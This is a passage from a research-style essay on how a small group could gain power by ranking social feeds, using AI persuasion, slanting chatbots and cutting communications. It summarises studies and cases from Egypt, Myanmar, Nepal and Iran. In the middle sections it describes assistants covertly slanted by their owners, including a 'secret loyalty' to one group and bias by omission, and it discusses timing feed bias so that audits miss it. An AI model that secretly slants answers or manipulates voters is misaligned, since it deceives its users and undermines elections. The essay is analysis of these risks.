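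The rate of switching, *s*, is the difficult number to estimate because people can change their stated attitudes without changing their vote. Suppose that 5 in every 100 users come to think the investigations into a candidate are unfair, but three of them already planned to vote for that candidate. If one in four of the remaining users switches because of this issue, *s* is 0.5 in 100. With a reach of 20 per cent, the margin changes by 0.2 points. It would change by 0.8 points if both remaining users switched, and by 2 points if all five were counted as switching.

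The X experiment gives reasons to expect that only part of a shift in opinion would turn into votes. The change in views of the Trump investigations seems to have occurred mostly among his more loyal supporters, and party identification, which predicts votes better than opinions on single issues, did not change. Some people who change their minds also don't vote, and rival campaigns have until election day to win them back. On the other hand, stronger feelings can bring out supporters who would have stayed at home, though each of them adds only one vote to the margin, while a voter who switches sides adds two.

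### Whether anyone would notice

The search experiments found that users are bad at noticing biased ranking. Outsiders are better at detecting it when the change is large. Talaga and colleagues could use public reaction counts to measure the demotion of news because it affected 40 organisations for years and they had other pages for comparison. Gauthier and colleagues used about 268,000 posts from each feed to detect a difference of about 3 percentage points in the share of conservative posts.

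A bias in ranking does not prove that anyone intended it. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) used automated accounts during the 2022 US midterm elections, before the main changes under Musk, and already found a small shift to the right, though the accounts a user followed mattered more. A ranking system that rewards replies and shares may favour one side because that side's posts provoke more of them. Twitter published much of its ranking code in 2023, but Duskin and colleagues argue that code alone cannot reveal the effects, which depend on who follows whom and what they post. An owner could therefore choose ranking weights that help a favoured party and defend them as good for business.

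Timing and targeting also help an owner escape detection. The results of the X experiment appeared in February 2026, two and a half years after it ended, and those of the audit appeared about 20 months after the election. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, a paper from Epstein's group, points out that search results and feeds disappear once people have seen them, leaving no record. An owner could also bias the feed only for undecided voters in a few districts during the last week of a campaign. An audit that averaged over all users would probably miss this, and Morosini and colleagues found that averages hid differences in how X treated different kinds of user.

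The owner's staff are a greater risk. Engineers have to make the change, and the company keeps records of it. Platformer's report that Twitter had boosted Musk's posts relied on people inside the company and appeared within days. Adjusting one ranking weight needs fewer people than that boost did and is easier to explain, but a company that tests its changes would see the political effect in its data.

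### Whether an owner has swung an election

Nobody has shown that a platform's owner changed the result of a national election by ranking what people see. Epstein told the Senate in 2019 that bias in Google's search results had given Hillary Clinton at least 2.6 million votes in 2016. Google disputes this. He recorded the results that a small panel of volunteers saw and estimated the votes from the effects in his experiments. He did not observe anyone changing their vote, and laboratory effects on people who don't know the candidates are a poor guide to a contest between two of the most famous people in the country.

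X in 2024 is a more plausible case, because its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump that July and researchers have found that its feed leaned towards Trump. Roughly a fifth of American adults use X, so the first column of switching rates in the table applies. Kamala Harris could have won by holding Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. For the feed to have cost her Pennsylvania, it would have had to switch more than 4 in every 100 voters on X to Trump. No experiment has found an effect on votes close to that size, but the X experiment ended a year before the endorsement, so it can't rule out such an effect in 2024. Musk also spent more than 250 million dollars on the campaign, so any effect of the feed would be hard to separate from the effect of his money.

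Even a successful intervention would have put Trump in office, not Musk. A platform owner who swings an election gains the president's gratitude, but the president commands the army, appoints the regulators and no longer needs the owner's help until the next vote.

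## Persuasion by AI systems under one group's control

A platform's owner can decide which arguments people see, but somebody else has to make the arguments. An AI system can make them itself and answer each objection within a second. Campaigns have long sent volunteers to talk to voters on their doorsteps, which is one reason they need many supporters. A small group could manage without volunteers if an AI system persuaded voters as well as people do and voters were willing to talk to it.

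### Conversations about candidates and policies

Before the 2024 American presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 citizens exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that these conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. They estimate that political advertising moves vote choice by less than one percentage point.

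The two figures measure different things, though. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 out of 100 still votes for Trump, so the change in votes may be much smaller than the change in support. The chatbots had larger effects, of 10 points or more, on people's views on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs, probably because fewer people had made up their minds about it.

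Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, having 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. A model trained with ten times as much computing power moved opinions about 1.6 points further, while giving a model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

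Adjustments that developers make after a model's basic training could matter more. In the most successful method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 draft replies would change the participant's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as a much larger model from OpenAI. Chatbots told to offer facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told simply to be as persuasive as possible. But the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

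### Against debaters and canvassers

A chatbot can change people's opinions and still be less persuasive than a good volunteer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with expert humans in four preregistered experiments, meaning that the researchers published their plans before collecting data. The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants.

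In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and they weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000.

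| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. After 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

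AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were barely more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the partner's claims were false.

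The rules of the experiment may have increased the AI's lead. The researchers stopped people from pasting in text, to keep out AI-written messages, and from typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaign could give its staff prepared paragraphs to paste. But even an AI system that only matched champion debaters would matter to a small group, because it could talk to a million people on the same evening, and no party has that many debaters.

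Most of the effect was gone when the researchers asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A group relying on such conversations would have to hold them shortly before a vote, or keep repeating them.

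### From opinions to actions

Someone who wants to fill a square with supporters or win an election needs people to act as well as agree. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked to AI models that urged them to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral subject.

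A conversation's effect on opinions did not predict how many people signed. Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, the correlation between the effects on opinions and on signing was 0.05, which is almost no relationship. The second experiment gave a similar result. An instruction to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a version that could combine every technique.

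Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. An AI system could therefore help a movement with many passive sympathisers get them to act. A group with few sympathisers would have to change people's minds first and then get them to act, and the technique that works well for the first task works poorly for the second.

The last of the June experiments also measured an action. An AI model competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either. These results are weak evidence about the actions on which a seizure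 of power depends, because people can lose their jobs or their freedom for joining a banned march or refusing an order, but they give up very little by signing a petition or donating part of a pound.

### Getting people to talk

Researchers paid all these participants to stay and talk, whereas a campaign has to find people who will do so unpaid. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that the number of people a message reaches deserves as much attention as its effect on each of them.

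In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found in their first experiment that a conversation with a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points. Including the cost of reaching voters, they estimated that chatbots would cost between $48 and $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. They still concluded that chatbots were not yet a substantial threat, because a campaign can expand its advertising far more easily than it can find people willing to chat.

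In the 2026 American elections, campaigns that texted voters with AI systems got few replies. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, had an AI system send 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7 per cent, had a conversation with it, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. The consultancy Vector Political reported 35,000 conversations from 3 million texts, or 1.2 per cent. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor had an AI assistant text 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. A little over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, so those replies almost certainly did not decide the result, and nobody measured how many of the people who replied changed their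 vote.

Suppose 1 in 100 texts leads to a conversation and 13 in 100 conversations persuade someone, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. A campaign would then need about 77 million texts and 770,000 conversations to persuade 100,000 people. Many of them would return to their earlier view within weeks, and changing someone's opinion on one policy may not change their vote.

Voters also dislike being contacted by AI chatbots on a campaign's behalf. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine hearing from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. Some read that a human campaigner would contact them, others that an AI chatbot would. On seven-point scales, people rated the chatbot nearly 0.6 points less acceptable than the human campaigner, and the organisation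 using it about half a point less favourably.

They were just as willing to take part, however, so the dislike seems to damage the sender's reputation more than it reduces the number of conversations, at least when people only imagine being contacted. A group that already has a bad reputation, or that uses another name, risks less damage to its reputation. Hiding the use of AI would not make it more persuasive, since Chen and colleagues found no difference between chatbots presented as human and chatbots identified as AI.

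Heavy spending on other uses of AI did not prevent defeat in November either. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, campaigns and their allies spent more than $187 million promoting AI-made advertisements, most of them Republican. The Democrats won by a wide margin, and two of the candidates mocked in the advertisements won their races. The advertisements may have gained the Republicans some votes, but not enough to win.

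### When both sides have the same tools

All these experiments measured one persuader at a time. In an election the other side argues back and can usually buy the same software. A liberal group in Wisconsin used it, while KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) cites experts who think Republican campaigns are adopting AI faster than Democratic ones.

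The June experiments allow a rough estimate of how an opposing campaign would affect one side's advantage. The estimate assumes that when two campaigns argue opposite sides to the same people, each campaign's effect subtracts from the other's. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test opposing conversations.

| What the opponent has | AI campaign's net gain straight afterwards (points) | Net gain five to ten months later (points) |
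|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| An equally good AI system | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the AI system's effect to 26 points would leave the bottom row unchanged, because neither side would gain if both had the system. A mediocre system that only one side had would give that side its full effect. For a group that wants to take power, having a system its opponents lack therefore matters more than how persuasive AI becomes on average.

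A group would find it difficult to keep a more persuasive model to itself. In the *Science* study, ten times the computing power added only 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, and the researchers made a small model that anyone can download as persuasive as one of the best commercial models of 2024. If a company refused to serve a rival party, the party would probably turn to such a model and lose a few points of persuasive effect.

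An audience is much harder to copy than a chatbot. A party with an excellent chatbot still gets about 1 reply for every 100 texts it sends, while the owner of a popular assistant has users who start conversations themselves. In discussing their June results, Hackenburg and colleagues write that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

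### Slanting an assistant that people already use

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project, cites surveys that put the share of American adults who ask AI systems about elections between 8 and 40 per cent, depending on the survey question. In a Yale study of about 2,500 regular chatbot users, conducted in October 2026, 36 per cent asked for help choosing a Senate candidate. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 per cent of conversations in which users had shared their political views, and Anthropic's Claude did so in 40 per cent. The researchers did not measure whether the recommendations were accurate or biased. An owner who wanted to help one candidate could have the assistant tell more users that this candidate was their best match, without needing to argue for the candidate.

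The best audits of current assistants have found only small slants. Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users in five states put the same questions to their own accounts just before the midterms, with ChatGPT's memory of them switched on and off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's party by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. A slant like this reinforces what people already think, so it does little to help any one faction.

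The follow-up is more revealing about control because ChatGPT's answers changed in less than two weeks, for whatever reason, and ordinary users had no easy way to notice. Before the election, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and 78 per cent of its answers to such requests cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built in. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports that when the researchers repeated the experiment with 167 users about a week after the election, ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers and never cited Democracy Works.

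Owners and governments have also deliberately shaped AI systems' answers, or appeared to. In May 2025, Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, began promoting claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which Musk had also publicised. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja, 2026) lists this case with two involving governments. A Chinese technical standard requires AI models to avoid content that violates "core socialist values", and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek refuses some questions about Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 barred federal agencies from buying models that incorporate ideas such as critical race theory.

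People noticed Grok's answers within hours because it raised the subject in reply to unrelated questions. A slant that works by leaving things out would be harder to notice. David Rand, who worked on both the *Nature* and the *Science* studies, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments containing only accurate claims can still mislead by omission. An assistant designed to slant its answers this way would have a form of secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users.

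Two experiments suggest how much a biased AI system could shift voters' preferences. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 935 registered American voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with leading models that had not been told to persuade them. Biden's lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, apparently because the models' answers favoured him. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022), from Robert Epstein's group, tested 1,138 American voters on an imitation of Amazon's voice assistant. A single biased answer raised the number choosing the favoured candidate by more than 40 per cent, but the candidates were Australian politicians whom the participants hardly knew.

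If the 3.9-point change that Potter and colleagues found carried over to real votes, a slanted assistant would change the national margin by about 0.3 points if 8 per cent of voters consulted it, and by about 1.6 points if 40 per cent did. The second figure is close to Trump's margin in Pennsylvania in 2024, but it assumes that one company supplies every user, that the effect lasts until polling day, and that no rival or journalist exposes the slant. Americans can choose among ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and can notice a slant in one by comparing it with another. China's government comes much closer to exclusive control because it blocks the main foreign assistants and regulates the domestic ones. It does not have to win competitive elections, so it gains control over what citizens learn and feel safe discussing, rather than votes.

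### Persuasion strong enough to replace supporters

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it reached superhuman general intelligence. In the extreme case, an AI system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would by itself give its owner a route to power. The owner would not need a crowd or existing allies among the officers, because the system could persuade the commander of the palace guard, the judge and the head of the tax office one at a time.

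AI has beaten champion debaters at changing people's opinions, which makes it superhuman in one sense, but moving opinions by a few points is very far from securing obedience. Suppose a plot needs ten particular officials, and the AI system persuades each of them with the 48 per cent success rate it had with opponents in the June experiments. It then has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of persuading all ten, and any official it fails to persuade can report the plot. With a 90 per cent success rate the chance rises to 35 per cent, and with 99 per cent to 90 per cent. A plotter can improve these odds by choosing sympathetic officials and sounding them out gradually, as human plotters do. However, the 48 per cent rate was measured on people answering questions about public policy, not on people deciding whether to commit treason.

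AI's advantage may not keep growing in the same way, because current systems already write faster than anyone can read and sending more claims would add little. Future systems could improve by choosing better arguments, speaking aloud, or building trust over months of daily use. The June experiments, in which the partners were strangers exchanging text, tested none of these. Repetition may matter most, because the effects of single conversations faded quickly. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can shift voting preferences by increasing amounts, but nobody has shown this for months of conversation about a contest that people care about.

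Ratings of how persuasive a message seems are poor evidence that extreme persuasion is near, because they rarely match the message's effect on people's opinions. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on such ratings. Tests on people with a strong reason to refuse would be better evidence. Researchers could tell participants that an AI system will try to talk them out of a month's pay, let them keep the money if they resist, and see how many give it up. They could run similar tests on bank staff, election clerks and military officers, who are trained to refuse improper requests, and allow a colleague or a second AI system to argue the other side. An AI success rate above 90 per cent in such tests would be alarming. So would effects that grew with each conversation, or a jump between generations of models much larger than the 1.6 points that a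 tenfold increase in computing power brought in 2025. Experiments so far have asked people to give up a few pounds at most, and companies have released stronger models since the last one ended in May 2026.

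## Cutting off opponents' communications

A group that can't persuade its opponents can still try to stop them from communicating with one another. Ruling parties once needed informers and militias to do this. Now a few officials can order telecoms companies to disconnect a whole city, and engineers can do it within minutes. It is less certain that disconnecting people stops them from acting together.

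### Five kinds of interference

In a total shutdown, internet providers stop carrying traffic between their customers and the rest of the world. This is easiest where few companies are involved. Bruce Schneier and Zach Rosson, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), give the example of a country with one mobile provider, or only two fibre-optic cables connecting it to the outside. Syria was close to this in 2011 because most of its access went through a single state-owned company.

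Governments can also cut only mobile connections, block specific services such as WhatsApp, allow access only to approved sites, or have platforms delete particular posts.

| Interference | Who must cooperate | What it costs the government |
|---|---|---|
| Total shutdown | Every internet provider, or the few companies that run the international links | Stops card payments, trade and officials' own online work; everybody notices |
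| Mobile cut-off | The mobile operators | Stops mobile payments and may hamper police; offices with fixed lines carry on |
| Blocking named services | Internet providers | Little money, but it angers the services' users |
| Approved sites only | Every provider, and domestic companies that can replace foreign services | Years of preparation; cuts businesses off from foreign customers and suppliers |
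| Selective deletion | The platforms, and staff who read posts | A large staff, but few users see any disruption |

Governments try to avoid these drawbacks. *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness* (Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo, 2020) notes that in Africa most ordinary people, who are more likely to protest, connect by mobile phone, while businesses use fixed lines. Ethiopia moved from national shutdowns to mobile-only ones. Other governments slow connections until they are unusable, which is less provocative than a complete cut. Togo's authorities did this from 9 a.m. to midnight every day for about two months in 2025.

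### How often governments do it

Access Now's *When repression meets resistance*, a summary of the digital rights organisation's records, lists 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The count includes blocks on platforms but not the deletion of posts. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, the full report by Rosson and Anthonio, links 125 of the shutdowns to armed conflict, 64 to protests and political instability, 12 to elections and 11 to school or university exams. Governments publicly acknowledged only a third of those linked to protests. Blocks on platforms rose from 58 in 2023 to 94 in 2025.

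These figures are a poor guide to how many people lost access. Iraq's exam shutdowns were counted as six, one per exam period, although they included 36 nationwide interruptions. Russia's government may have caused hundreds or thousands of local mobile outages, which it justified as defence against drones, but Access Now had confirmed only 17 shutdowns inside the country. Myanmar and India together account for about half the total, and many of their shutdowns covered only a township or a district.

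Long-serving rulers also use shutdowns. Rydzak and colleagues report that 11 of the 14 African heads of state who had been in power longest by early 2019 had ordered at least one.

### Ways round a block

People usually get around a block on a service by using a virtual private network, or VPN. It sends a user's traffic through a computer abroad over an encrypted connection, so the local provider can't see which sites the user visits. A VPN doesn't work in a total shutdown, because it needs an internet connection.

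Mesh messaging apps work without a provider because they pass messages from phone to phone by Bluetooth. Each hop covers at most about a hundred metres, so the apps can work in a crowded square, but not between towns unless a chain of users connects them.

Satellite services such as SpaceX's Starlink connect a small dish on the ground directly to satellites in low orbit. Governments can't switch these services off through a local company, so they target the dishes. Rosson and Anthonio count 14 shutdowns of satellite access in seven countries in 2025, up from four in 2024. In Myanmar, armed forces on several sides closed Starlink cafés and confiscated equipment. Iran made it a crime to buy or use an unauthorised terminal. Dishes are also expensive, and there are usually only enough for a small part of the population.

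### What Chinese censors delete

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) studied the posts that Chinese censors remove. Their software collected posts from 1,382 Chinese sites in the first half of 2011, before the censors could read them, and then checked repeatedly which had disappeared. They gathered about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics and analysed a random sample of 127,283.

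Chinese censors targeted collective action, and even vicious criticism of the government did not make deletion more likely. When a burst of posts concerned a protest, or another event that might bring people together offline, censors removed about 80 per cent of them, whether they attacked the state or supported it. On other subjects, they removed about 10 per cent. The event didn't have to be political. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, people rushed to buy iodised salt because of a rumour that it protected against radiation, and the censors deleted posts about that too.

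If the censors understood their job, they thought a government could survive people knowing that others were unhappy, as long as those people couldn't agree on a time and place to act. This strategy relies on preventing coordination rather than hiding discontent. The data come from before Xi Jinping took power in 2012. His government has become less tolerant of criticism, so it may have lost confidence in the strategy.

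Deleting posts on this scale took many people. King and colleagues report that individual sites, under threat of fines or closure, employed up to 1,000 censors each, and that the state had another 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors. In 2011 the censors read posts largely by hand. AI models can now sort posts far more cheaply, so a government or platform could do the same work with a much smaller staff, though a government would still need the sites to obey it.

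### Whether students wanted the uncensored internet

A censor doesn't have to stop everybody from reaching blocked information. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing a free tool for accessing the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Free access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive information. Nearly half never used the tool, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites.

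Other students also received temporary encouragement to read foreign news, including payments for answering quiz questions about it. They kept reading after the payments stopped, so their earlier lack of interest was not permanent. According to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, newly exposed students were 42 per cent more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong. They also became more pessimistic about China's economy and government, and were 64 per cent more likely to consider studying abroad.

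Chen and Yang found that students passed on some of what they learned to others, but the effect was small. In a simple model that combined this limited spread with the low demand for uncensored information, censorship survived even if a large number of citizens had uncensored access.

The experiment measured knowledge and attitudes, and its subjects had no protest to join. They had also grown up behind the barrier, so the experiment can't show how people react when they suddenly lose a service they use.

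### Whether shutdowns reduce protest

The best-known argument that shutdowns backfire comes from the political scientist Navid Hassanpour, who studied Egypt in 2011. In his model, as Slee (2011) describes it, people are points in a network, and each joins a protest once enough of their contacts have joined. A few will protest whatever others do. Someone with many contacts hears from many people who are staying at home, and so is discouraged from joining. If the government cuts the long-distance connections, the same person hears only from neighbours and family.

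Suppose a student will march if a quarter of her contacts are marching. Six of her 40 online contacts are marching, or 15 per cent, so she stays at home. If communications are cut, she can talk only to eight people in her building. She will join if three of them are marching (38 per cent) but not if only one is (13 per cent). The model predicts that a shutdown will increase protest where the early protesters are spread across many neighbourhoods, and reduce it where they are few or all live in one place. Slee notes that the model leaves out political preferences and the information itself. He found Hassanpour's reading of the Egyptian evidence possible but was not convinced.

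Studies of many shutdowns have mostly not found that they reduce protest. Rydzak and colleagues plotted daily demonstrations and riots before, during and after shutdowns in African countries between 2017 and mid-2019, and found no strong or consistent effect. Where a run of protests was already under way, protests usually spiked or continued much as before after the shutdown. In Ethiopia in December 2017, one of the two days with the largest number of peaceful demonstrations fell in the middle of a social media block. Rydzak and colleagues picked cases in which people were already on the streets, so their work doesn't cover protests that a shutdown prevented from starting.

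India has enough local shutdowns for statistical comparison. In *A cork or a faucet*, Belenkov and Sedashov (2025) used daily records from Indian districts between 2016 and 2022 and found that a shutdown on one day predicted more protests in the same district the next day. But they had no attendance figures, and they warn that a shutdown may break one large march into several small ones with fewer people in total.

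In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), Rydzak found that internet shutdowns in India were much more strongly associated with increases in violent action than with increases in peaceful action. He suggests that people who can't coordinate turn to tactics that need less coordination. This shift might help a ruler, because soldiers who would hesitate to fire on a peaceful march may be more willing to fire on a riot.

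All these comparisons are hard to interpret because governments shut down networks when they expect trouble. For example, officials in a district that normally has two protests a day might cut the internet on a day when they foresee ten. If seven take place, the shutdown has prevented three. A researcher who compared that day with an ordinary one would see five more protests and might conclude that the shutdown had caused them. Controlling for earlier protests reduces this error because they help to predict later ones, but officials may also know things that the records leave out.

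The shutdown itself does not always cause anger either. Garimella, Karekurve-Ramachandra and Collis, in *Personal Experience and Public Support for Internet Shutdowns in Rural India*, describe growing public support for shutdowns in India, which has had more of them than almost any other country. People may accept a shutdown if they believe it prevents riots or rumours, particularly when shutdowns are frequent and short.

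### Shutdowns and killing

Governments may also want a shutdown so that they can use force without witnesses. In *Repression Technology* (2020), the political scientist Anita Gohdes used software to sort reports of killings in Syria into targeted and indiscriminate ones. Areas with better internet access had more targeted killings, and areas with limited access had more indiscriminate ones.

She explains the pattern by what the government could see. When people are online, security services can watch them and identify individuals. A shutdown cuts off that source of intelligence, and the services fall back on shelling a neighbourhood or shooting into a crowd.

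In a CPH Tech Policy Brief based on her book *Repression in the Digital Age* (2023), Gohdes compares daily killings during Syria's nationwide internet shutdowns with those in the weeks before and after. She concludes that the government timed the shutdowns to coincide with offensives against the opposition. In November 2019, Iran's authorities cut the internet for a week during mass protests. Gohdes finds that they meant to hide the violence and frighten witnesses into staying silent even after the connection returned. Worldwide, nationwide outages are associated with more state violence.

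The shutdowns probably did not cause most of this killing, since the same commanders planned both. Shutdowns also make deaths harder to report, so the true difference may be larger than the measured one. The severest form of control over communications tends to come with soldiers and police who are prepared to kill, which complicates any attempt to replace a mass following with digital control.

### Egypt, January 2011

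Protests against Egypt's President Hosni Mubarak began on 25 January 2011. According to *The 'Kill Switch' as 'Suicide Switch'* (Gerbaudo, 2013), the government blocked Facebook and Twitter for several hours that afternoon, but activists quickly found copies of the sites and the block ended the same evening. Shortly after midnight on 28 January, the main internet providers went offline within minutes. The state owned the cables that carried most of the traffic. The government spared one provider, Noor Data Networks, which served the stock exchange. In the morning, mobile phones stopped working in most cities.

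That day more than 200,000 people came into central Cairo, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 on 25 January. Hassanpour (2017), in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, describes how protests that had been concentrated around Tahrir Square broke out all over the city. By 6 p.m. protesters had overwhelmed the police, and the government called in the army, which remained practically neutral. Mubarak resigned on 11 February, after 18 days of protests in which hundreds of people died.

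Some activists had expected the cut and had collected email addresses and announced meeting points well in advance. After communications were cut, people relied mostly on word of mouth, and satellite television kept showing the protests.

Gerbaudo interviewed 15 middle-class activists to find out why the blackout had not kept people at home. They described friends who went out because they were furious at losing their phones, could no longer follow events from their bedrooms, or were looking for a brother or sister. One woman's cousin had mocked the idea of a revolution through Facebook, but he joined the march after the government shut Facebook down. The blackout also showed that the government did not believe state television's claims that nothing serious was happening.

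These interviews cover only people who came out, so they miss anyone the blackout kept at home. The rise in numbers also had other causes. The activists had planned 28 January as a major day of protest, the Muslim Brotherhood had given its support, and it was a Friday, when many Egyptians gathered at mosques. Gerbaudo accepts that the movement had shifted from the internet to the streets by then. The blackout probably added to the crowd, but nobody knows how much of the increase it caused.

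### Myanmar after the coup of February 2021

Myanmar's army arrested the elected leaders before dawn on 1 February 2021, while phone and internet connections failed in much of the country. Over the next few days it blocked Facebook, then Twitter and Instagram, and on 6 February it cut the internet nationwide for about a day. Huge marches still took place. In mid-February the army began cutting connections every night, when soldiers and police were making arrests. In March it turned off mobile data, which most people depended on, and later restored some of it for approved services.

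Hundreds of thousands of people downloaded Bridgefy, a mesh messaging app, in the first days. Others used VPNs or, near the border, Thai SIM cards. Civil servants, doctors and bank staff went on strike. The army responded by shooting protesters, and a local monitoring group had counted more than 700 dead by mid-April. Many opponents then took up arms.

Myanmar's army has never stopped interfering with communications. The Human Rights Research Center reports that the army has complete control of the telecommunications network, and that a law of January 2025 punishes unauthorised use of a VPN with up to six months in prison. Access Now counted 95 shutdowns in the country in 2025. The military imposed 76 of them, and others, including resistance groups and neighbouring states, imposed the rest. An aid worker in Tamu, near the Indian border, said that people there run for shelter when their phones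 lose signal, because it means an air strike is coming.

Four years of shutdowns neither ended the resistance nor restored the army's control of much of the countryside. But the generals still ran the state when they held an election on their own terms in December 2025.

### Nepal, September 2025

Nepal's government blocked far less of the internet than Egypt's and lost power much faster. On 4 September 2025 it blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, because they had not registered under new rules, but it left the rest of the internet on. TikTok had registered, so protesters could still use it, and many people reached the blocked sites through VPNs.

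When the block began, young people were already sharing posts about corruption and the wealth of politicians' children. It also affected families with no interest in politics, since millions of Nepalis use these apps to call relatives working abroad. On 8 September crowds gathered in Kathmandu and police opened fire. The government lifted the block that night. The next day protesters set fire to the parliament building, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. Rosson and Anthonio report more than 75 dead and 2,000 injured.

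The block gave people with different complaints something to be angry about on the same day, and they could still organise. The police shootings probably did more to bring the government down, since the crowds grew after the killings and did not go home when the platforms returned. The army helped to evacuate ministers but did not clear the streets to keep Oli in office.

### Iran, January 2026

Iran had prepared for years to cut off communications. Its connections to the global internet pass through two organisations, and it had built a domestic network on which banks and approved services could operate without those connections. After its war with Israel in June 2025, it introduced prison terms for using Starlink, and possibly the death penalty for using it against the regime.

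Protests over the collapse of Iran's currency began in late December 2025 and spread across the country. On 8 January 2026 the authorities imposed a national communications blackout, which Rosson and Anthonio call one of Iran's most comprehensive and prolonged. People with smuggled satellite terminals got some videos out, and the government used jamming equipment against the terminals.

Security forces then killed far more protesters than in the other three cases. By 12 February a US-based rights group had confirmed 7,002 deaths and was still investigating more than 11,730 others. The government published a much shorter list of deaths. The protests had not brought it down when the United States and Israel began a military campaign against it some weeks later.

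### Why two governments fell

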